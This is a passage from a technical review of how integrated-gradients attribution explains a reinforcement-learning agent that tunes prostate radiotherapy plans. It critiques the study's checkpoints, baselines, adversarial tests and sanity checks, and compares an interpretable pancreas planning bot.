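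Abrar and colleagues calculated R in two ways, from the change in each organ's score and from the change in its dose violation, which is how far the curve exceeds its limits. The two can differ considerably. In the earlier rectum example, going from 60% to 56% cuts the violation from 5 percentage points to 1 without changing the score.

Similarity under the score version was below 0.1 for Agent_10 and Agent_C, around 0.15 for Agent_14 and Agent_16, and around 0.2 for Agent_18 and Agent_20. It was much higher under the violation version, at around 0.5 for the last three checkpoints and clearly lower for the other three, with a minimum of about 0.25.

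Agent_10 and Agent_C had significantly lower similarity than Agent_16 by both versions (p < 0.01), while Agent_14 was significantly lower only by the violation version. Agent_16 did not differ significantly from the two later checkpoints by either version, so the improvement seems to have levelled off by step 160,000.

Abrar and colleagues think the violation version better reflects how the agent makes decisions, because a useful adjustment may reduce an excess without immediately earning points. This is plausible for an agent trained to maximise its total reward over many steps. But some of the difference between the versions may come from the coarser scale of the score version. If an adjustment changes no score, R is three zeros and has no direction to compare with the attributions.

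Even the higher figure indicates only a moderate match. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, where 0 degrees is a perfect match and 90 degrees means no relation. The researchers call a similarity "high" above 0.15 for scores and above 0.4 for violations, but these cut-offs seem to describe their own results rather than follow an outside standard.

### Fewer steps and fewer settings

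The later checkpoints also planned more efficiently. The step counts below are averages over the plans that reached the maximum score.

| Checkpoint | Similarity, by score | Similarity, by violation | Full-score plans (of 195) | Steps taken | One-way steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent_10 | below 0.1 | clearly lower | 143 | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Agent_C | below 0.1 | clearly lower | 176 | 18.0 | 13.0 |
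| Agent_14 | about 0.15 | clearly lower | 190 | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| Agent_16 | about 0.15 | about 0.5 | 191 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Agent_18 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 | 177 | 12.2 | 9.4 |
| Agent_20 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 | 185 | 14.0 | 9.1 |

Agent_10 averaged more than 20 steps, so the 20-step limit used in training evidently did not apply here. Its average final score was still 8.75. The 52 plans that scored below the maximum missed it by an average of slightly less than one point, the value of a single criterion.

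The last column shows what Abrar and colleagues call the "ideal" number of steps, which is how many adjustments it would take to get from the starting settings to the agent's final settings without reversing direction. An agent that raises a weight five times and lowers it once has taken six steps, but four would have brought the weight to almost the same value. It might be possible to reach a good plan in fewer steps than the ideal number, since other settings closer to the start might also score 9.

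The difference between the last two columns indicates how much the agent went back and forth. It falls from 7.4 steps for Agent_10 to 2.6 for Agent_16, but is 4.9 for Agent_20, about the same as for Agent_C. Abrar and colleagues write that later agents have a smaller difference, but this trend does not continue through Agent_20.

The later agents also concentrated their probability on fewer actions. The researchers measured this with the entropy of the policy, −Σ p ln p, averaged over the steps of each plan. Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and 2.89 when all 18 are equally likely. It fell from about 0.6 in early checkpoints to about 0.3 in later ones. For example, a policy that gives one action a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally among the other 17 has an entropy of about 0.6. If the leading action has about 96% instead, the entropy is about 0.3.

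These percentages depend on the base of the logarithm, but the later agents are more decisive in either case. In their August 2025 preprint, Abrar and colleagues gave the same two entropy figures with a formula that uses base-10 logarithms, so one of the formulas is presumably a mistake.

All six checkpoints mainly changed the weights, and the later ones left more settings at their starting values. In full-score plans from Agent_10 and Agent_C, the rectum and bladder weights sometimes ended higher than they began and sometimes lower. The later checkpoints mostly moved each weight in one direction.

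Abrar and colleagues listed Agent_16's leading actions across 606 planning steps while testing their choice of baseline. The preference for weights also appears in this list.

| Leading action of Agent_16 | Planning steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the target's weight | 331 | 55% |
| Lower the rectum's weight | 130 | 21% |
| Lower the rectum's dose threshold | 68 | 11% |
| Lower the bladder's dose threshold | 48 | 8% |
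| Lower the bladder's weight | 25 | 4% |
| Raise the bladder's weight | 4 | 1% |

The other 12 actions never ranked first. They include all six that change a volume setting, so in practice this agent used only some of the controls its designers gave it.

Across the six checkpoints, Abrar and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between similarity by violation and the number of planning steps. They conclude that agents that respond to the right organs choose adjustments with a "global effect", which improve the whole plan and need less correction later. The data fit this explanation, but the six checkpoints came from one training run, so longer training could have improved both measures separately.

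The researchers also use their findings to explain why training on a single patient was enough. They argue that to earn the reward, the agent had to learn which violation was lowering its score and which adjustment would reduce it, and that this knowledge should carry over to other anatomies. They did not test this explanation on the two public datasets from their first paper. All 39 patients in the attribution study came from the same collection as the training patient.

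### Why would the agent give the rectum less priority?

Lowering the rectum's weight reduces the penalty for overdosing the rectum, so a reviewer who saw it in a log might think it was a mistake. In their first paper, Abrar and colleagues classed this adjustment as "non-reasonable" for plans that failed all four rectum criteria, and the agent gave it almost no probability for those plans. In the attribution study, however, it was the second most common leading action of the most reliable checkpoint.

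To find out what promotes this action, Abrar and colleagues took two runs per patient and collected the steps where the curves favoured it over all others. They found 398 such steps for Agent_10, about five per plan, and 128 for Agent_16, fewer than two per plan.

When the agent lowered the rectum's weight, the rectum and bladder were generally within their dose limits, while the target usually received too much dose. In the early checkpoints, the positive attributions came mainly from the target curve. In the later ones, the target's hot spots were less severe but more of the bladder curve was close to its limits, and the positive attributions came from both curves. The rectum was therefore usually the structure that could receive more dose at these steps.

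The adjustment helps the other two structures because the optimiser weighs the penalties against one another. The table below starts with three equal weights and uses the agent's actual factors of 0.6 and 1.65.

| Adjustment | Steps | Target : bladder : rectum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 : 1 : 1 |
| Lower the rectum's weight | 1 | 1 : 1 : 0.6 |
| Lower both organs' weights | 2 | 1 : 0.6 : 0.6 |
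| Raise the target's weight | 1 | 1.65 : 1 : 1, or about 1 : 0.6 : 0.6 |

Suppose the target has a hot spot, the bladder is slightly over a limit and the rectum is well within all its limits. Lowering the rectum's weight raises the relative priority of the target and the bladder, so the optimiser can move some dose into the rectum to reduce the other two violations. Raising the target's weight would also reduce the hot spot, but it would make the bladder less important relative to the target.

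In the preprint, the researchers wrote that such an adjustment "paradoxically" eases both violations, but they gave no figure. In the published version, they checked how often this happened at steps where the target and one organ both exceeded their limits and the agent lowered the weight of the other organ. The adjustment reduced both violations in 77.7% of these cases for Agent_16, 79.8% for Agent_18 and 76.0% for Agent_20.

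This is good evidence that the adjustment usually does what the attributions suggest, because the researchers measured its effect on the dose directly. But the adjustment failed to reduce both violations in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. The percentages also leave out the organ that lost priority, so they don't show how often its dose rose above a limit. Agent_16 met all nine criteria in 191 of its 195 final plans, so any such harm was nearly always temporary. The researchers also didn't report how often another adjustment would have helped at the same steps, so the agent may have made a good choice when a better one was available.

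For a safety review, the example means that the type of adjustment alone is a poor warning sign. An alarm that sounded whenever the agent lowered the rectum's weight would interrupt many sensible steps. It would be more useful if it sounded only when the agent lowered that weight while the rectum was already over its limit.

### Why the fastest version was not the best

Agent_18 needed the fewest steps, 12.2 on average, but it reached the maximum score in only 177 of 195 runs. Agent_16 averaged 13.7 steps and reached it in 191. A clinic would almost certainly prefer Agent_16, because 14 more plans that meet every criterion matter more than an extra step or two.

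Abrar and colleagues attribute the difference to how the checkpoints use the weights. As training progressed from Agent_14 to Agent_20, the agent relied increasingly on raising the target's weight. One such step has almost the same effect as lowering the weights of both organs, which takes two steps (see the table of weights). The effects are not identical, because the penalty for underdosing the target has a fixed weight, but the difference is small because the TPS enforces target coverage and so leaves little underdose to penalise.

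The shortcut of raising the target's weight saves steps by reducing the priority of both organs together, but it can't help a patient whose bladder needs more protection while the rectum could accept more dose. Agent_16 still lowered the rectum's weight separately when that was useful. According to the researchers, Agent_18 and Agent_20 had come to rely too heavily on the shortcut to do this often enough.

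This explanation rests mainly on the final settings of the successful plans. The researchers did not test whether lowering an organ's weight would have made Agent_18's 18 unsuccessful runs succeed. Some of their counts also complicate it. The dose-volume curves favoured lowering the rectum's weight at 160 steps for Agent_18 and 128 for Agent_16. The cell state favoured it about equally often, at 75 steps for Agent_18 and 76 for Agent_16. Only the hidden state differed sharply, favouring it at 19 steps for Agent_18 and 187 for Agent_16.

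These figures are counts of steps, so they don't measure how strong each influence was. They still suggest that Agent_18 may have responded to the curves much as Agent_16 did, but that its memory steered it away from this adjustment.

Agent_18's average step count also makes it look somewhat faster than it is, because the average excludes its 18 unsuccessful runs but only 4 of Agent_16's. If harder cases take more steps, failing them lowers Agent_18's average. Its speed advantage would disappear if it had succeeded in 14 more runs at about 33 steps each.

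### What the memory seems to hold

In the preprint, Abrar and colleagues wrote that the exact interpretation of the agent's 64 memory values "remains unclear". They found only that, at steps where lowering the rectum's weight was the leading action, the memory and the attributions for the dose-volume curves changed in similar ways from early to later checkpoints. In early checkpoints, most cell-state values were near zero, with occasional large spikes, and the curve attributions were concentrated in isolated hot spots in the target. In later checkpoints, the cell-state values were more evenly spread, more of them had positive attributions, and the target and bladder curves contributed more broadly.

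For the published version, Abrar and colleagues tested whether the agent's memory records dose violations. They gave the agent artificial curves in which every value was 1 for a structure in violation and 0 for a spared one. The agent processed each of the eight possible combinations for three structures ten times in a row, and the researchers recorded its memory after each pass. They plotted the resulting 80 cell states and 80 hidden states with t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a plane and places similar lists close together.

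The points formed distinct clusters for the different combinations in both the cell state and the hidden state. Abrar and colleagues conclude that the memory serves as a "dose-violation memory".

The result shows that the memory depends on which structures are in violation, which is necessary for their conclusion but not sufficient. Almost any network with a memory would probably produce separate clusters if given eight very different inputs ten times each. The inputs were also far from realistic, since a target curve of zeros means the target received no dose. A memory should still hold information after the input changes. The researchers could test this by showing the agent a rectum violation followed by several acceptable curves, then checking whether its memory still differed from that of an agent that had never seen the violation.

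### Does the agent plan like an experienced human?

Abrar and colleagues conclude that the agent behaves much like an experienced human planner, because it learned to change only a few key settings in few steps, as experienced planners do. They also suggest that its strategies could help train planners, and that planners could watch the attributions during planning and step in when a decision looks unreasonable.

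The study supports the part of this comparison about the agent. By step 160,000, the agent had come to rely on a handful of adjustments, with changes to the weights leading at 81% of Agent_16's steps, and it reversed itself less often than before. The part about human planners is unsupported, because no planner took part in the study and the researchers cite no evidence for their description of how experienced planners work.

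That description looks doubtful, because planners in an earlier prostate study made more than a few changes to a few settings. *Quantitative comparison of automatic and manual IMRT optimization for prostate cancer* reports that they adjusted the dose-volume objectives on average 11 to 33 times for the rectum, 4 to 14 times for the bladder and 2 to 6 times for the femoral heads. Agent_16 needed fewer than 14 adjustments in total. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the planners had more organs to protect and used different software.

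The earlier study also suggests that resembling a human planner is not always an advantage. Its researchers think that planners' repeated back-and-forth adjustments may have made beam intensities in the manual plans needlessly uneven, so the machine needed more radiation output to deliver the same dose. If so, an agent that avoids such reversals would improve on those planners in this respect.

"Human-like" can also describe how an agent is built. Gao and colleagues used it in the title of their head-and-neck study, where one part of the network chooses which setting to change and another chooses the direction. They designed this division to mirror how planners make decisions, then compared the agent's plans with clinical ones. That comparison shows how good the plans were, but not whether the agent makes decisions as a planner does, because quite different methods can produce similar results.

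To find out whether the prostate agent plans as people do, researchers would need to record experienced dosimetrists working on the same patients, with the same nine settings and starting values. They could then compare which setting the agent and the dosimetrists changed first, how often each reversed a change, and whether the dosimetrists also lowered the rectum's weight when the target and bladder were over their limits.

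## What can attribution over dose-volume inputs not show?

Attribution can indicate which parts of the dose-volume curves made the prostate agent favour an adjustment. It cannot show that the adjustment will lead to a safe plan, and it can mislead readers even about why the agent favoured it. These problems come from the attribution method and its all-zero baseline, the curves themselves, the agent's memory, and the small number of agents studied.

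### A baseline that is not a plan

The TPS would not return the all-zero baseline or the intermediate inputs on the path from it. A real dose-volume curve always starts at 100% volume, so the zeros do not describe even an untreated patient.

Abrar and colleagues also acknowledge that the baseline became less neutral during training. Suppose two checkpoints both give an adjustment a probability of 0.90 for the same plan. If the earlier one gives it 0.06 at the baseline and the later one 0.40, the attributions add up to 0.84 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.50 for the later one. A reader might conclude that the plan had less influence on the later checkpoint's output, although both give the adjustment the same probability.

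The researchers argue that the zero baseline represents a complete absence of planning information and so allows a fair comparison between checkpoints. To test how much this choice matters for Agent_16, they raised the baseline for the bladder and rectum curves from 0 to 0.005, then to 0.01, and compared the new attribution maps with the original ones for the leading action at each planning step. They left the target's baseline at zero because raising it would have broken the limit on hot spots.

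For every type of adjustment, the average cosine similarity between the maps was at least 97.4% at an offset of 0.005 and at least 87.8% at 0.01. Abrar and colleagues conclude that the attribution trends are robust to a biased baseline.

That conclusion seems too strong. A cosine of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of 29 degrees, and an offset of 0.01 presumably means only 1% of the organ's volume. The score's limits for the bladder and rectum lie between 20% and 55%, so a baseline that just met them would be at least 20 times as far from zero at those points. The paper also gives the larger offset as 0.01 in the text but 0.1 in a figure caption. If 0.1 is correct, the maps are considerably more stable than the text implies.

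The test covered only one of the six checkpoints and did not shift the baselines for the target curve or the memory. The missing checkpoints matter because the study's main argument depends on comparing checkpoints. The shifted baselines were flat lines, which are no more realistic than zeros. A more informative test would take the baseline from a real plan that just meets every criterion and repeat the analysis for all six checkpoints. The researchers intend to try baselines that adapt to the network, as Morasso and colleagues recommend.

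### Which point on the curve?

Neighbouring points on a 100-point dose-volume curve have similar values, so a network can learn to rely on any of several neighbours with almost the same result. Suppose 30% of the rectum receives at least 70 Gy and 29% receives at least 71 Gy. If one agent adds 0.4 times the 70 Gy value to the probability of protecting the rectum, and another adds 0.4 times the 71 Gy value, the first adds 0.12 and the second adds 0.116.

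| | Credit to the 70 Gy point | Credit to the 71 Gy point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.120 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Second agent | 0 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

The agents behave almost identically on any smooth curve, but their attribution maps highlight different points. A network's random starting weights alone may determine which point it relies on. Implementation invariance does not prevent these differences, because it requires equal attributions only for networks that give the same output for every possible input, including curves that no plan could have.

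The best remedy is to add up the credit over a stretch of the curve, which gives nearly the same total for both agents. Abrar and colleagues combine the points into blocks of ten for their statistics on individual actions and add up whole curves for their similarity measure. This loses precision, since a total for the whole rectum curve cannot show whether the agent responded to the part that breaks a limit.

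Adding up the attributions along each curve also doesn't help if different organs' curves move together. The agent trained on a single patient, so it saw the target, bladder and rectum curves change only in the combinations that this one anatomy allows. It may have learned to use one organ's curve as a sign of the dose to another. The attribution would then correctly credit the curve that the network used, but a clinician could easily misread why the agent acted.

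### Two plans with the same curves

A dose-volume curve also omits where the dose falls. The following invented example shows a slice through the target, divided into nine equal-sized voxels, with a prescription dose of 80 Gy. The urethra, which runs through the prostate, passes through the middle voxel.

| Row of the slice | Plan A (Gy) | Plan B (Gy) |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 86, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80 |
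| Middle | 80, 80, 80 | 80, 86, 80 |
| Back | 80, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80 |

In both plans, every target voxel receives at least 80 Gy and one in nine receives 86 Gy, so the target curves are identical. The hot spot receives 107.5% of the prescribed dose, below the score's limit of 109.6%. It is in a corner of the target in plan A and on the urethra in plan B.

If the bladder and rectum curves also match and the agent's memory is the same, the agent assigns the same 18 probabilities to both plans. Integrated gradients then gives identical attributions, and both plans get the same score. No attribution method could distinguish the plans, because the network receives the same input for both.

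The designers could give the urethra its own curve and add a criterion for it to the score. That would solve this case, but the new curve would still not show where in the urethra the dose falls. A physician can see the hot spot immediately on the dose map, so a display of attributions over dose-volume points should never replace the map.

### Decisions that depend on memory

A planner who watched heatmaps during planning, as Abrar and colleagues suggest, could not interpret the agent's 64 memory values. If those values accounted for most of an action's probability, a heatmap of the dose-volume curves alone would be a misleading explanation of the decision.

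Completeness partly solves this problem, because the display could include the memory's total contribution. A large total would warn the clinician that the current curves do not explain the choice. To measure the memory's influence more directly, a developer could find two runs that reached nearly the same curves by different routes, swap their memories and check whether the leading action changes. This test would show when the memory affects the choice, but not what information it holds.

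### A sensible reason can lead to a poor plan

The network assigns its probabilities before the TPS computes the next plan, so the attributions contain no information about the dose that an adjustment will produce. Lowering one organ's weight did not always reduce the other two violations, and the attributions could have looked just as sensible when it did not.

This limits another use that Abrar and colleagues propose, in which a clinician who wants to restrict the dose to a particular organ uses the heatmaps to find the most effective actions. A heatmap for "lower the bladder's dose threshold" shows what makes the agent likely to choose that action, but not how many gray the action would spare the bladder. Running the optimiser with each candidate adjustment would measure that reduction directly. This is feasible on the researchers' system because their similarity measure already requires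 the effect of all 18 adjustments at every step.

Attribution also cannot show that the score is right. The agent's nine criteria leave out the femoral heads. If the agent spared the rectum by sending more dose through them, the attributions might correctly point to the rectum curve and the plan could still score 9. Abrar and colleagues acknowledge that what the agent learns depends on its reward. They suggest training with stricter limits than those in current clinical protocols, because dose standards vary between institutions and tumour sites.

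A reviewer with a specific concern might still use attribution to find a gap in the score. If a clinic has a rectum limit at a dose where the curve never affects any action, the reward may not include that limit. The reviewer would then have reason to check the list of criteria, which is quicker to read than a set of heatmaps.

### What can six checkpoints establish?

The link between higher similarity and fewer planning steps is based on six checkpoints from one training run, so they are not independent examples of planning agents. By the violation measure, they also form only two rough groups, early and late.

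Almost any quantity that rose during training would have produced a similar correlation. Calculated from the published step counts, the correlation between a checkpoint's training step and its average number of planning steps is −0.89. A researcher could therefore predict much of the gain in speed from the training step, without calculating any attributions.

The significance tests indicate that Agent_10's attributions matched the dose improvements less well than Agent_16's across the same patients, but not that a second training run, with different random starting weights or a different patient, would develop in the same way. The design does have the strength that the checkpoints share the same network structure and reward, so the differences between them must come from training. The obvious next step would be to repeat the comparison over several runs, which would be practical at about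 seven days per run on a desktop processor.

Similarity also predicted reliability poorly. Agent_14 had clearly lower similarity than Agent_18 by the violation measure but reached the maximum score more often.

The paper also doesn't report how much similarity chance would produce, so the best checkpoints' moderate similarity of 0.5 is hard to judge. A fixed preference for one adjustment could raise the similarity. Agent_16 favoured raising the target's weight at more than half of its steps, and this adjustment mainly helps the target. The target curve also stays near 100% up to the prescription dose, so its values are far from the zero baseline and may receive large attributions at every step. Attributions and improvements could then agree on the target most of the time, even if the agent hardly responded to the details of each plan. To check this, the researchers could pair each step's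 attributions with the improvements from a randomly chosen step and see how far the similarity falls.

Above all, similarity does not measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what determined the output. If an agent chooses a helpful adjustment for a bad reason, a faithful attribution would have low similarity. An unfaithful method might still have high similarity if it highlighted every overdosed organ. Testing faithfulness requires changing the inputs that received the most credit and checking whether the agent's probabilities change as the attributions imply.

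### Small changes to the curves

Abrar and colleagues did change the inputs in their first paper, but they did so to test the agent's decisions. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether raising or lowering each of the 300 dose-volume values would do more to weaken the leading action. It then moves every value by the same small amount, ε, in the more harmful direction. They applied it to 30 plans at each of three levels, for both the actor-critic agent and the group's earlier Q-network agent.

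| Change to each value (ε) | Leading action changed, actor-critic agent | Leading action changed, Q-network agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 30 (0%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| 0.01 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| 0.1 | 16 of 30 (53.3%) | 28 of 30 (93.3%) |

A change of 0.001 is too small to see on a plotted curve, but it could seriously affect the Q-network agent. In one example, the plan scored 3, and the Q-network agent would have raised the score to 4 by lowering the rectum's dose threshold. After the attack, it chose to raise the rectum's weight instead, and the score fell to 2.26. The actor-critic agent made the same choice for this plan before and after the attack, and that choice raised the score to 5.

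Abrar and colleagues explain the difference by the gap between the two leading actions. The actor-critic agent's probabilities for these actions differed by 67 percentage points on average, so a small change rarely reversed their order. The Q-network's action values were much closer together.

The actor-critic agent is clearly the more stable of the two, but even with no changes in 30 attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. The researchers also caution that this attack may be weak against an agent with several suitable actions to choose from, and they plan to try stronger attacks. At 0.1, however, the attack can produce curves that no real plan has, so the 53.3% is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary errors, such as a slightly misplaced organ outline.

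The test covered only the agents' actions, not their explanations. An agent can keep the same leading action while its attribution map changes considerably. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites two studies that manipulated the explanations of neural networks. For the prostate agent, the only related evidence is the baseline test, in which an offset of 0.01 turned some maps by about 29 degrees on average. That test used a different checkpoint and moved the baseline instead of the plan, so it can only suggest that the maps may be less stable than the actions. Repeating the attack and comparing the attributions before and after would show whether they are.

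### Would a network with random weights give the same map?

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for any explanation method. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the method's maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot show anything the network learned. In the second, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

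Some popular methods for image networks failed. Guided backpropagation, for example, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. With integrated gradients, a bird was still recognisable in the maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of points by absolute credit stayed similar. But the signs changed, and the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

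The bird remained visible because integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a zero baseline, that difference is the input itself, so its pattern carries over into the map. Dose-volume curves also have a strong pattern, with high values at low doses and zeros above the maximum dose. A heatmap over them will therefore tend to look orderly even if the network has learned nothing useful.

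The prostate study's comparison of an untrained network with trained ones resembles the first check, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. An untrained policy probably gives all 18 actions similar probabilities for any plan, so by completeness its attributions must sum to nearly zero. They will grow once the network learns any preference, sensible or not. A better check would randomise Agent_16's weights and compare the signed ranking of the 300 points, which does not depend on the overall size of the attributions.

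Later work partly defends integrated gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods using unmodified gradients do respond to random weights. Randomizing only the last layer of an image network reduced the rank correlation for integrated gradients to near zero.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the sanity check itself because its results depend on the data. The paper uses images containing several objects, only one of which determines the label, so it is known what a good map should highlight. Even guided backpropagation passed the check on these tasks. The paper also notes that nobody knows the correct map in ordinary use.

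A developer could apply the same idea to planning by training a network of the same design to follow a known rule, such as lowering the rectum's dose threshold whenever its V75.5% exceeds 55%, and checking whether integrated gradients identifies that part of the curve. Failure would be a strong reason not to rely on the method for the real agent, though success would not prove that it works there.

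### From a heatmap to a testable claim

Reinforcement-learning researchers have also drawn unreliable conclusions from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect an agent's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on these maps. Only 3 of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

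They then tested three plausible claims by changing the state of a video game instead of editing the image. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not follow the gap as expected. In Amidar, a maze game, enemies near the player seemed to be highlighted more than distant ones, but the researchers measured this and found essentially no relationship between distance and highlighting.

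The most worrying result involved the score displayed in Amidar, which the saliency map highlighted almost constantly. When the researchers altered the displayed number in four ways, the agent's performance fell by different amounts but the maps stayed much the same, so an observer could not have used them to predict the loss of performance. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but should not serve as explanations on their own.

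Their experiments used three other kinds of map and agents without memory, so the results do not carry over directly to integrated gradients on the prostate agent. But they recommend that a claim specify what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should follow, and this format suits planning well. For the prostate agent, the claim might be that the overdosed part of the rectum curve has positive attributions because the agent has learned to detect a broken limit, and that the agent therefore protects the rectum when the limit is broken.

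This version can be tested. A researcher could use the TPS to produce a series of plans for one patient, with rectum V75.5% rising gradually from 50% to 60%, and record the probability of protecting the rectum. If the agent detects the limit, the probability should change most near 55%. The agent has memory, and Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on such agents, so the researcher should start every trial from the same saved memory.

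The prostate study has more supporting evidence than most of the claims in that review, but its dose measurements support only the claim that the adjustments usually help, not that the agent detects limits.

Chen and colleagues offer a numerical test of whether attributions account for an agent's choices. In Pac-Man, they found that attribution methods could give very high scores to food and ghosts too far from the player to affect it for many moves. They therefore counted each part of the input as support for the action it favoured most, gave priority to nearby parts, and predicted the agent's action from the combined support. Agreement is the share of these predictions that are correct. For the prostate agent, each of the 300 dose-volume points would count as support for one of 18 adjustments. Low agreement would indicate that the attributions are a poor guide to the agent's choices, or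 that the memory often determines those choices.

The 2026 survey by Saulières distinguishes explanations of a single action, a sequence of actions, and a whole policy. Integrated gradients explains a single action. The conclusion that the prostate agent follows a "global tuning strategy" is about sequences of actions and the whole policy, so it depends mainly on the separate evidence about step counts, final settings and dose changes.

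### Different behaviour, same attribution

The broadest criticism is mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the credit it would get on its own.

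The theorem concerns what the model would do if one input changed a little. The two invented policies below depend only on the rectum's V75.5%, which is 60% in the current plan.

| Rectum V75.5% | Probability of protecting the rectum, policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 60% (current plan) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Both policies' outputs rise from 0.10 at the baseline to 0.70 at the current plan, so integrated gradients gives the rectum a credit of 0.60 in each case. But if the rectum dose gets worse, policy A protects the rectum more and policy B protects it less, so a physicist who knew only the credit could not tell which policy is dangerous.

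Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any model family flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, which covers ordinary neural networks. Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours. The rule's specificity is its guaranteed rate of correctly recognising one behaviour, and its sensitivity is its guaranteed rate for the other. For every such rule,

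specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. This is partly because the baseline is distant, which lets the model's behaviour far from the current plan affect the credit. The theorem assumes a baseline outside the range of changes that the user cares about, and an all-zero baseline is well outside that range for most clinically important points on a dose-volume curve.

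This is a worst-case result, and a trained network may be far from the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether attributions predicted the effect of changing an input by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods based on the local slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

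A baseline that set every input to zero generally did worse than one that set each input to its minimum. But zero was the average value in those data tables, while it is the lowest possible value on a dose-volume curve. The prostate agent's zero baseline is therefore closer to the minimum baseline, although both baselines often performed close to random guessing.

The strongest argument for using attribution on the prostate agent is that its network may be simple enough for attribution to work. The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. The agent has about 20,000 parameters and takes smooth curves as input, so it may behave almost linearly between similar plans, but nobody has measured this. Integrated gradients also still does what it was designed to do, which is to divide the difference between the current output and the baseline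 output among the inputs. The errors arise when a reader treats these shares as a prediction of what the agent would do for a slightly different plan.

For that prediction, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect more than 90% of a model's real responses to 5% changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. A network as small as the prostate agent's could complete these runs in seconds. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so testing all 300 points freely would be impossible. A developer would instead have to vary a few clinically meaningful quantities, such as the rectum volume at high dose, and use curves that a real plan could have.

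## Can a planning agent be built so that its decisions are readable?

If an agent's rule is simple enough to read, a reviewer can see how it would respond to a slightly different plan without having to infer this from attributions. Researchers have tried to build such agents in three ways. One group replaced the neural network with a table of weights, another split each decision into visible stages, and several have used language models that write a reason for each change. Only the table of weights lets a reviewer work out the agent's next action by hand.

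### A planner made of weights

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable planning bot for pancreas stereotactic body radiation therapy*, trained a planner that chooses its actions by a weighted sum. The patients receive five large doses, totalling 25 Gy to the primary target and 33 Gy to a smaller boost target within it. The stomach, duodenum and bowel lie close to the boost target, and less than 1 cubic centimetre of each may receive 33 Gy. The planner therefore mainly has to bring the high dose as close to these organs as the limits allow.

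The state is a list of gaps, each of which is the dose wanted for a structure minus the dose achieved. Every action has its own weight for every gap, and its action value is

Q(s, a) = Σₙ θₐₙ × (wanted doseₙ − achieved doseₙ)

The trained planner always takes the action with the highest value. In a hypothetical example, the boost target is 2 Gy short of its intended dose (a gap of +2) and the stomach is 1 Gy over its limit (a gap of −1).

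| Action | Weight for target gap | Weight for stomach gap | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a minimum dose for the boost target, except within 6 mm of the organs | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Add a minimum dose for the boost target right up to the organs | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Cap the dose to the stomach and the 6 mm around it | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 |

The planner takes the first action. A reviewer can also calculate when the choice would change. If the stomach's excess rose above 2.4 Gy and the target stayed the same, capping the stomach dose would have the highest value. Finding such a threshold in a neural network requires searching over many altered inputs.

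This design also makes the baseline problem much easier, because a baseline of zero represents a plan in which every dose is exactly as wanted. With that baseline, integrated gradients would credit each gap with its weight times its size. The weights also give the correct change in each action value for a small change in the plan.

### Nineteen actions

The prostate agent changes existing settings, while each of the pancreas planner's 19 actions adds a constraint with a fixed priority to the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues based these actions on what their clinical planners commonly do.

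| Number of actions | Constraint added |
|---|---|
| 6 | Minimum dose for the primary or boost target, leaving out its overlap with the digestive organs or with those organs enlarged by 4 or 6 mm |
| 9 | Maximum dose for the bowel, duodenum or stomach, enlarged by 2, 4 or 6 mm, and set 2 Gy below a current dose figure |
| 4 | Maximum dose for the part of the primary target outside the boost, the liver, the kidneys or the spinal cord |

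The margins add spatial information that dose-volume figures lack. Capping the dose to the stomach and the 6 mm around it specifies where the dose should fall off, which a stomach limit doesn't do. Planners often draw such auxiliary structures by hand, and Zhang and colleagues argue that dose-volume constraints alone can't handle the local trade-offs around the pancreas.

Training compares the predicted value of an action with what followed. The difference is

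δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

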